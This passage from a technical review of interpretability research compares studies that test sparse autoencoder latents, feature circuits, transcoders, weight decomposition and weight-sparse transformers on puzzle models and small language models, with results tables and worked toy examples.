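Rodrigues and Kang also ranked latents by activation size, which is weak evidence that the network uses them. Even so, removing the top 16 on Sudoku lowered performance by 0.95 points more than removing 16 random ones (p = 0.0003). The difference is small and disappears for larger sets, but $R$ can't explain it if the effects are additive. The study lists ranking by attribution as future work.

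The researchers also looked for latents that specialise in one Sudoku variable and found none. A latent qualified only if its strongest correlation was more than twice its next strongest. A latent for broken rules could hardly pass this test, because the probe directions for row, column and box violations were nearly identical (cosine similarities of about 0.95), so it would correlate with all three.

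### Latents in other puzzle experiments

In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) trained SAEs of the same size on the released HRM, but ranked latents by the impact of ablating them. Some of the top latents had effects concentrated in two corridors of a maze or two boxes of a Sudoku, but many other high-impact latents had no such clear region.

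The study relied mainly on a different test, which added noise to the state of one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In HRM's Sudoku states, about 37 percent stayed in the same box, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. This shows that cells influence their neighbours more than they influence distant cells, but not whether the network depends on a small set of latents, because the noise didn't follow the latents' directions. The clearest latents were also selected examples, and the study doesn't compare the accuracy lost by removing top-ranked latents with the accuracy lost by removing random ones.

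Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) had more success with ordinary, non-recurrent transformers in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their networks take as input a list of connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a goal, and output the path. The two networks they studied solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes.

The researchers trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer. They checked that replacing the activations with their reconstructions left the networks' behaviour unchanged, a check missing from the HRM study. They then trained a decision tree for each possible connection to find the latents that best predicted its presence. One network had a single latent for each connection, while the other had two, one specific to the connection and one that responded more generally to the semicolon after it.

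Setting these latents to a high value made the networks choose paths as if a connection had been added or, when set to zero, as if one had been removed. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. The researchers also traced the latents to attention heads in the first layer, which copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon. Replacing those heads' outputs changed the latents as expected.

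This is good evidence that the latents are part of the mechanism, but they represent the map. The networks find a path through it in later layers that these SAEs don't cover. This is like finding the marked numbers in the marker task but not the addition.

### Copying, rules and translation in Gemma-2-2B

Hoang and colleagues found small sets of latents that Gemma-2-2B needs for four tasks whose instructions or examples are in the prompt. In the copying task, a random sequence of words recurs, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time. In the labelling task, certain pairs of trigger words go with certain labels, and the model must find a pair among distractors. In the third task, the model must apply made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The fourth task is translation.

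The selection rule was based on how often a latent was active, regardless of what it seemed to mean. A latent had to be active at the last token on at least 90 percent of all examples. It also had to be active there on at least 90 percent of the examples in at least 90 percent of the prompt families. Prompts in the same family shared a template or a set of rules. This rule excludes latents for particular words.

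The researchers then zeroed each set at the last token and added the original reconstruction error back, so that the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction couldn't cause a drop in accuracy. For comparison, they ablated 20 matched control sets. They used only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy without ablation was 100 percent.

| Task | TopK latents removed | Accuracy | Control | ReLU latents removed | Accuracy | Control |
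|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 5 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| Labelling | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 | 25 | 76.5 | 93.4 |
| Rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 | 78 | 71.3 | 94.4 |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 | 27 | 89.9 | 98.7 |

Removing nine of about 65,000 latents therefore destroyed most of the model's ability to do the labelling task. The two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, yet removing five TopK latents lowered the copying score by 35 points, while removing five ReLU latents lowered it by 4. If Hoang and colleagues had used only the ReLU dictionary, copying would have looked far more distributed.

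The controls can't match the selected latents perfectly, because the rule selects every latent that is active on nearly all the prompts, so any control must be active less often or less evenly. This mismatch is unlikely to explain the labelling result. Even if the controls were active only half as often as the selected latents, doubling the drop they cause would give about 13 points, compared with 82 for the selected latents.

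It is less certain that these latents are specific to the tasks. The overlap between the TopK sets for copying and labelling implies that four of the five copying latents were also among the nine labelling latents. Hoang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model uses a shared component for tasks set in the prompt. But a latent that is active at the end of almost any question would also pass the selection rule, and the study doesn't measure how the ablations affect ordinary text prediction.

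### Value-like and pointer-like latents

The selected latents illustrate a distinction between values and pointers, which Hoang and colleagues borrow from programming. A value-like latent holds information that stays the same across contexts, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared.

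Suppose a latent signals "copy now" with strength $t$, and attention supplies the vector $v(c)$ for the word to copy in context $c$. If later layers multiply the two, their contribution to the output is

$$t\,v(c)$$

Setting $t$ to zero removes $v(c)$. When the word is "apple", the score of "apple" falls, and when it is "car", the score of "car" falls. The latent adds the same direction to the activation each time, but its effect on the output depends on the prompt. If there were 100 equally common words with perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average effect would be a tenth as long as each one.

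The measured effects are consistent with this account. Across all tasks and dictionaries, Hoang and colleagues selected 239 pointer-like latents, counting a latent once for each task in which it was selected. They could classify the shape of the effects for 80 of them. Of these, 74 had scattered effects and only three consistently pushed the output in one direction.

To find value-like latents, researchers used a task in which the model names a city's country. They trained a mask to select latents whose values could be swapped between prompts to change the model's answer. Among the latents with enough data, 14 to 36 percent had effects confined to a few dimensions, depending on the dictionary. But only 25 of more than 10,000 had effects along a single direction.

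The two groups came from different selection rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a latent's role. It does show that inconsistent effects are no reason to dismiss a latent, because some latents with such effects belong to sets that the model clearly depends on.

### Circuits made of latents

The sets above come from one layer, but *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) connected latents across layers. It used SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the activations between layers in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Its graph has a node for each latent at each token position and for each reconstruction error.

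To find the nodes that matter for subject–verb agreement, they compared pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each node, they used attribution to estimate the effect of switching it to its value in the other sentence. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the gradient at ten points between the two values. They then averaged the effects over examples, kept the nodes whose average effect was above a threshold, and estimated the connections between those nodes in a similar way.

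With the rest of the network held at average values, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on the task, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes left the models unable to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors in place, so these latents are necessary and the errors can't compensate for their loss.

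The errors matter more for sufficiency. When the researchers excluded the errors of the activations between layers, the circuits' performance dropped sharply, and adding more latents couldn't fully restore it. Excluding only the attention and MLP errors reduced performance less. Error nodes also make the circuits look smaller than they are, since each node is a whole vector that can carry many uninterpreted signals. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the tests, because early latents often respond to particular words that don't recur in the test sentences.

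Small circuits were interpretable. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", both Pythia and Gemma had latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, latents that detect the boundaries of the clause between subject and verb, and latents that promote the matching verb form. Gemma also had latents that track the subject's grammatical number throughout the phrase. But the interpreted circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each recovered only 21 percent of the model's performance.

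In a second test, Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifiers relied heavily on gender. A researcher read the 67 latents in Pythia's circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Zeroing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 percent and lowered the share of answers that matched gender from 87.4 to 54.0 percent. Zeroing 55 random latents changed almost nothing.

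Random latents are a weak control because most are inactive on any given text. A better comparison used the true labels to choose the 55 latents in the circuit that contributed most to the gender bias, and accuracy was nearly the same as with the latents chosen by human labels. So the human labels identified about the right latents, although the task was to remove a piece of information, not to explain a computation.

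### A circuit can miss what matters for one input

Averaging effects over examples finds latents that matter often, but an individual input may depend on a different one. *How Do SAE Circuits Fail?* tested this in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, using prompts that ask for the first letter of words starting with E. Over 5,000 prompts, two latents had an average attribution about ten times that of any other. On roughly 20 percent of the prompts, a latent other than these two had the highest attribution, so a circuit containing only the two would omit the most important one.

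The study assumed that a sparse circuit would consist of these two latents but did not build or run one, so we don't know how often such a circuit would get the letter wrong. The main latents might still contribute enough to get the letter right on many of the 20 percent.

Feature absorption, a natural explanation for the missing latents in the E study, seems to account for few of them. In absorption, a latent for one particular word can take over first-letter information, which Chanin and colleagues warn makes circuits of latents harder to describe. An absorbing latent should point partly in the same direction as the general one. In their example, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the first-letter probe and the general latent had about 0.6, which suggests a similarity of about 0.07 between the two latents. In the E study, only 6 percent of the missing latents had a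 similarity above 0.025 with either main latent.

That threshold is so low that many directions would exceed it by chance. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, about 22 percent of random directions would exceed it for at least one of two fixed latents, and the study found that nearly a quarter of latents in general did. The missing latents were therefore less similar to the main ones than random directions would be. *How Do SAE Circuits Fail?* concludes that the computation is diffuse. It could also be sparse on each prompt but use different latents on different prompts, and the averages can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

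### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in almost every part of the design.

| Experiment | How latents were chosen | Reconstruction error | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, marker task | Correlation with counts and positions | Not stated | None | Small |
| Rodrigues and Kang, HRM | Activation size | Discarded | Random latents | Same as comparison |
| Spies and colleagues, mazes | Prediction of connections | Discarded, but harmless | Reconstruction alone | Path changes |
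| Hoang and colleagues, prompt tasks | Active on nearly all prompts | Kept | Matched latents | Up to 82 points |
| Marks and colleagues, biographies | Estimated effect, then human judgement | Kept | Random latents | Gender bias nearly gone |

All the positive results come from experiments that chose latents for their link with the task or their estimated effect on it. These experiments also kept the reconstruction error or checked that losing it did no harm. The HRM study did neither of these things, and it ranked latents by activation size, which doesn't require any link with the task. Such a link isn't enough for a positive result, though, since Xu's latents had one too.

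Rodrigues and Kang suggest that recurrence could also lead to a more distributed code, because a state that the network reuses at every step must hold the puzzle, the partial solution and any intermediate results at once. They trained a recurrent transformer with a single state that solved 51.4 percent of the Sudokus, but they don't report the SAE test on it. Dictionaries can still be useful in recurrent models. In *WriteSAE*, Young built one for the updates that recurrent language models write to their memory. Substituting a dictionary entry for an update worked better than an ablation of matched size in 92.4 percent of 4,851 cases.

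The tasks also differ. Hoang and colleagues measured a single next token, whereas a Sudoku answer has 81 cells. If HRM had a latent for the digit 7, removing it could spoil at most the nine cells that contain a 7. Average cell accuracy would therefore fall by at most about 11 points, even if HRM needed the latent to place every 7. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply the same procedure to both kinds of network. The first step would be to test HRM with latents ranked by attribution and the reconstruction error kept.

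### Performing an operation or triggering it

Even the labelling result doesn't establish what the nine latents do, because removing a latent that starts an operation can do as much damage as removing one that carries it out.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-1 2B lists such as "hot → cold, big → small" and looked for latents that make it continue the pattern. One group, active earlier in the prompt, detected which task the examples showed. A second group was active mostly on the arrow, just before the answer. Disabling the first group also disabled the second.

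The researchers call the second group task-execution latents. Adding one of them to the activations for a prompt without examples made the model more likely to perform the task, and most of these latents helped with only one task or a few similar ones. But an antonym latent adds the same direction whether the word is "hot" or "big", so it can't contain the answer, and other parts of the model have to look up the word's opposite. In this report's terms, the latent triggers the execution. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein raised the log-probability of answers to mathematics problems by swapping in a small set of latents from runs with step-by-step reasoning. This result calls for similar caution, because Ma and colleagues found that supposed reasoning latents often respond to stock phrases. The swapped latents could carry intermediate results, or they could put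 the model into a different mode.

Swapping a latent's strength between two prompts for the same task can help tell these apart. A trigger has roughly the same strength in both prompts, so swapping it should leave the answer unchanged, even though removing it makes the model fail. Swapping a latent that holds an input or a result should change the answer in a predictable way. Hoang and colleagues selected the value-like latents for countries because they passed such a test, but report no such test for the pointer-like latents.

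The agreement circuits go further. Their latents for singular and plural carry the information that determines the answer, and the connections trace its path from the subject to the verb. But this task only requires the model to carry one piece of information past a clause. Addition is harder to recognise in a graph like this. Suppose a network adds two numbers modulo 8 and has one latent for each possible value of the first number and one for each possible sum. If the second number is uniformly random, each value of the first number leads to every sum equally often. Averaged over inputs, all 64 connections between the two groups of latents would have the same strength, and the graph would look the same if the network subtracted the numbers instead.

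## Do dictionaries trained on a layer's computation recover its mechanism?

An SAE trained at one layer doesn't model the step from a computation's inputs to its result, so some researchers instead train transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can have understandable latents and a low error but still produce the layer's outputs by different steps. Such a transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness and might behave differently from the layer on unfamiliar inputs. SAEs avoid this kind of error because they only describe what activations contain. If an SAE's latents are understandable and reconstruct the activations well, its description is valid whatever the network does next.

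In an informal, preliminary note, Olah expects the problem to have limits because each transcoder replaces only one step. By analogy, two sorting programs that had to hold the same memory contents after every operation would probably be the same program.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on the MLPs of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but training compares its output $\hat{y}$ with the MLP's output instead of the original activation:

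$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The benefit is that connections between latents become simple. If latent $i$ in an early layer writes along $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$h_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.3, latent $i$ contributes 0.6 when its strength is 2 and 1.5 when its strength is 5. The factor 0.3 comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every input. But the connection between two SAEs on either side of an MLP runs through all the MLP's neurons, and its strength changes with the input.

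The same product shows which tokens directly activate an early latent. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the researchers could guess, without looking at any text, that it responds to Polish surnames. Transcoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

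Models often carry one feature through several layers, and separate transcoders represent it again in each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Its latents read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k\to\ell}\, h_k$$

The researchers substitute these predictions for the MLPs to build a replacement model, then draw an attribution graph showing how its latents lead from a prompt to an answer. They applied the method to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, the Haiku graphs revealed mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, planning and inhibiting hallucinations. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Qwen3-4B.

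Checking such a graph requires a task whose mechanism is already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The cross-layer transcoder also had latents that promote later years, but they worked differently. One promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 06 and 14, and promoted completions from about 10 to 30.

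Goodfire selected these latents with a single prompt and suspects that many similar latents cover other ranges. Together, they might make the same comparison as the neurons, but in pieces. Olah considers this kind of tiling less simple, but not unfaithful. But even if the whole set made correct predictions, that wouldn't show that GPT-2 makes the comparison in pieces.

### A latent for a repeated input

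Olah's toy model has an exact answer. The original layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two neurons per entry:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found these two latents for each entry. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, recur in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

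$$p\;\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, so this latent is unfaithful. It appears because the ordinary solution uses three active latents on $p$, while the new solution uses only one. The three ordinary latents shifted to stay inactive on $p$. Feature absorption in SAEs has the same cause. In Olah's experiments, these latents appeared when the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty was high enough.

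The output on $p$ is correct, but for the wrong reason. Suppose $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, and no other latent is active. If we lower the first entry of $p$ to 0.9, the original layer lowers only the first output to 0.9. The transcoder lowers all three. The Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input, reveals the difference. For the first three entries at $p$, it is

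$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices. In this example the penalty is 6, although the reconstruction error is zero. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would be too expensive, but multiplying both by a random vector $v$ gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant:

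$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$$

With this penalty the latent for $p$ disappeared, though the ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

Jacobian matching has at least two weaknesses. First, a transcoder can match the Jacobian using latents with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian even though they are hardly active. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that are also used for other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce the interference as well as the mechanism.

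### A skipped step

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, because its latents can write past the next layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

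$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

So $i$ is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Four first-layer latents detected the four inputs for which $i$ is 1 and wrote the final answer directly. Four others activated when one of the XORs was false.

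The original network can't compute the answer if the connection between its layers is cut, but the transcoder represents the computation without that connection. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn a second-layer latent that read the intermediate values.

The shortcut results from the sparsity penalty. A first-layer latent is already active to reconstruct the first layer, so if it also writes to the second layer, the dictionary needs one fewer second-layer latent. If the penalty counts active latents, the extra write adds nothing to it. Other versions penalise the length of the vector formed by concatenating a latent's writes to all layers. For $N$ equal writes, this length grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, so one latent writing to 16 layers has a penalty of 4 units, compared with 16 for a separate latent in each layer.

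Shortcuts need more latents as the computation grows. A lookup table of the cases where every XOR is true takes 4 latents for two XORs but 1,024 for ten, because each XOR can be true in two ways. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for more complex inputs.

One reader suggested strengthening the result by finding inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network disagree. The researchers liked the idea but argued that a transcoder could match the network on new inputs and still be unfaithful, since two programs can multiply all numbers correctly by different methods. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs.

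The toy network itself supports the researchers' point. One could replace its two steps with a single layer of four terms such as

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

one for each true case. The sum of these terms equals $i$ for every input between −1 and 1, including all the fractions, so testing fractions would reveal nothing. The two differ outside that range. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. (The trained transcoder's weights differ from this ideal version, so it might fail sooner.) An intervention separates them without unusual inputs, because changing $e$ alters the answer only in the original.

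Another reader asked whether the circuit matters if a one-layer transcoder can do the whole task. The researchers answered that the transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that model used two steps. Matching Jacobians layer by layer should in principle penalise the one-layer shortcut, because the real second layer responds to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, while the transcoder's prediction for that layer does not.

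### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, latents in the first two layers accounted for nearly all of the top answer's score with the cross-layer transcoder, while contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

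Both results fit the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also shift towards early layers, because it is meant to represent a persistent feature once, where the feature first appears. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut. The Gemma comparison also used public dictionaries from different groups, so other differences in training could have contributed to its result.

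In one case study, the per-layer and cross-layer graphs disagreed about how Gemma-2-2B completes a line of the MIT software licence, which it has memorised. The model continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contained latents for forms of the word "sell" and latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents and suggested that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

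One reader objected that the transcoder might just have missed one feature in one case. The researchers replied that the loss makes such omissions more likely, and that they were preparing more cases. They also conceded that the cross-layer graph could be right about the licence, because steering shows only that the verb latents can influence the answer, not that the model normally relies on them there. They proposed penalising the writes to each layer separately as a remedy. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

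Researchers can also trace the MLP's own neurons instead of using a replacement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, whereas Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than latents for their agreement circuits.

### Sparse connections between SAEs

Another option is to keep the real MLP and train the SAEs on either side of it so that few of their latents interact. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. They added a penalty on the Jacobian between the latents:

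$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial h_j^{\text{in}}}$$

With $k$ active latents on each side, at most $k^2$ entries are nonzero, which keeps the computation manageable. This penalty makes connections fewer and weaker, whereas Jacobian matching makes them agree with a known target. The signal passes through the original MLP, so the method can't replace the MLP with another mechanism, but it can favour latents whose connections happen to look simple.

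*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark for such methods. The benchmark ranks the connections between two SAEs by estimated importance, keeps only the strongest, and measures how far the model's output moves from the original. Repeating this for different numbers of connections gives a curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better. In a model with 216,000 weights, Jacobian SAEs improved the total score by 8.5 percent over ordinary TopK autoencoders. They did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last.

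The researchers also introduced staircase SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary includes the latents of all earlier layers. They report a 63 percent improvement across whole transformer blocks in a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections, but the staircase design has many more possible connections. If the first dictionary has $n$ latents, the third has $3n$ and the fourth $4n$, so there are 12 times as many possible connections between them as between two ordinary dictionaries with $n$ latents each.

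| Transformer block | Possible connections (TopK = 1) | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −7% | −53% |
| Second | 6 | +65% | −73% |
| Third | 12 | +107% | −83% |
| Fourth | 20 | +126% | −89% |

Lower scores are better, so in the last three blocks the design did worse before the division. Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents can improve a relative score. Across MLPs alone, however, staircase SAEs improved the total absolute score by 19 percent. The largest model tested was GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, and repeating the main experiments takes no more than 100 GPU hours. The benchmark measures how few connections preserve the output, but it doesn't compare those connections with a known mechanism.

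### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders replace MLPs and leave attention unexplained, so they are little help with Xu's main marker networks, which have no MLPs. Weight decomposition works on any weight matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a first version, in which every component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by writing each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

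$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A small network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1, and requires the model's output to stay the same. The multiplication therefore leaves a subcomponent with importance 1 intact, but can weaken one with importance 0 by any amount. A penalty keeps the importances low.

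These conditions discourage the method from learning mechanisms that the original layer doesn't have, which transcoders can do. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights, so if one memorised a repeated input, others would have to cancel it elsewhere. Randomly ablating subcomponents would often disrupt that cancellation.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, it found five subcomponents that matched the columns of the weight matrix almost exactly. When the researchers inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix, the method split it into only two pieces, whereas a transcoder can keep dividing a linear map into finer latents. A third network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found one subcomponent per function in the input matrix but treated the output matrix as a single mechanism,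 which the earlier method had divided into about 100 parts. The researchers had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the correct mechanism can be open to interpretation even in a toy model.

Random ablation can miss cancellations between subcomponents. Suppose one adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 3. Removing either one shifts the margin by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, and weakening each by a random amount shifts it by only 1 on average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore also searches for the most damaging combination of ablations and trains against it, a method it calls adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

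VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Some attention subcomponents spanned several heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by verbs such as "is". The researchers also used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

Random ablations raised the original model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level it had already reached after 27 percent of its training compute. With only the important subcomponents left, the loss was 2.94, equivalent to about 12 percent of the training compute. The divergence between the ablated and original outputs grew from 0.8 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every adversary, but this leaves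 open how much robustness is enough.

With the same number of active units, VPD reconstructed the MLPs better than transcoders did when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although VPD was still more robust to a change of objective between training and testing.

Larger models are harder to decompose, partly because the training signal has to come back from the model's final output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents a method, ASPD, that instead requires the active components of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's own output. Each component is switched on by one latent of an SAE-like dictionary trained alongside the components. ASPD was tested on one matrix from each of three models. A language model was shown five examples, four of which activated the same component, and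 had to pick out the other one, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD's components were recognised at chance level in Gemma and barely above it in Qwen. On Qwen, the largest model, a transcoder did about as well as ASPD.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the known mechanism for indirect object identification. They found components for its established steps, such as detecting the repeated name and directing attention away from it. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern for the second of these steps. But some components were less specific than the known mechanism. For example, one responded to the token after any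 name, rather than only the token after the name that mattered.

The researchers knew the circuit before they looked for its parts, so this doesn't show that they could have discovered the circuit. ASPD also omits the losses that VPD uses to keep components removable in any combination, because they gave mixed or worse results in the researchers' tests. Without those losses, ASPD could learn a component for a single repeated input, as in Olah's model, because that component would reproduce the matrix's output with fewer active pieces.

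### Models with sparse weights

Researchers can train a network to have few connections instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

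For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest set of units that could perform the task with all other units fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's units severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal.

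A circuit for nested lists gave a stronger test because it predicted a mistake. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat one with a single bracket. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens would be above it at 0.2, but the same brackets in 20 tokens would be below it at 0.1. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

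Other circuits may be less reliable. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results on models trained on simple stories, then applied the search to a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy using about 30 units, compared with about 10 in the circuit for choosing the right pronoun. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do.

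Drori also searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right. This criticism applies to the search rather than the sparse training. Drori set the removed units to zero instead of their averages, and suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. One reader recommended random or adversarial ablations, as in weight decomposition, so that the search can't rely on removing units whose effects happen to cancel.

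*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence that doesn't depend on finding a circuit. It reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach frontier models. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string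 with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.
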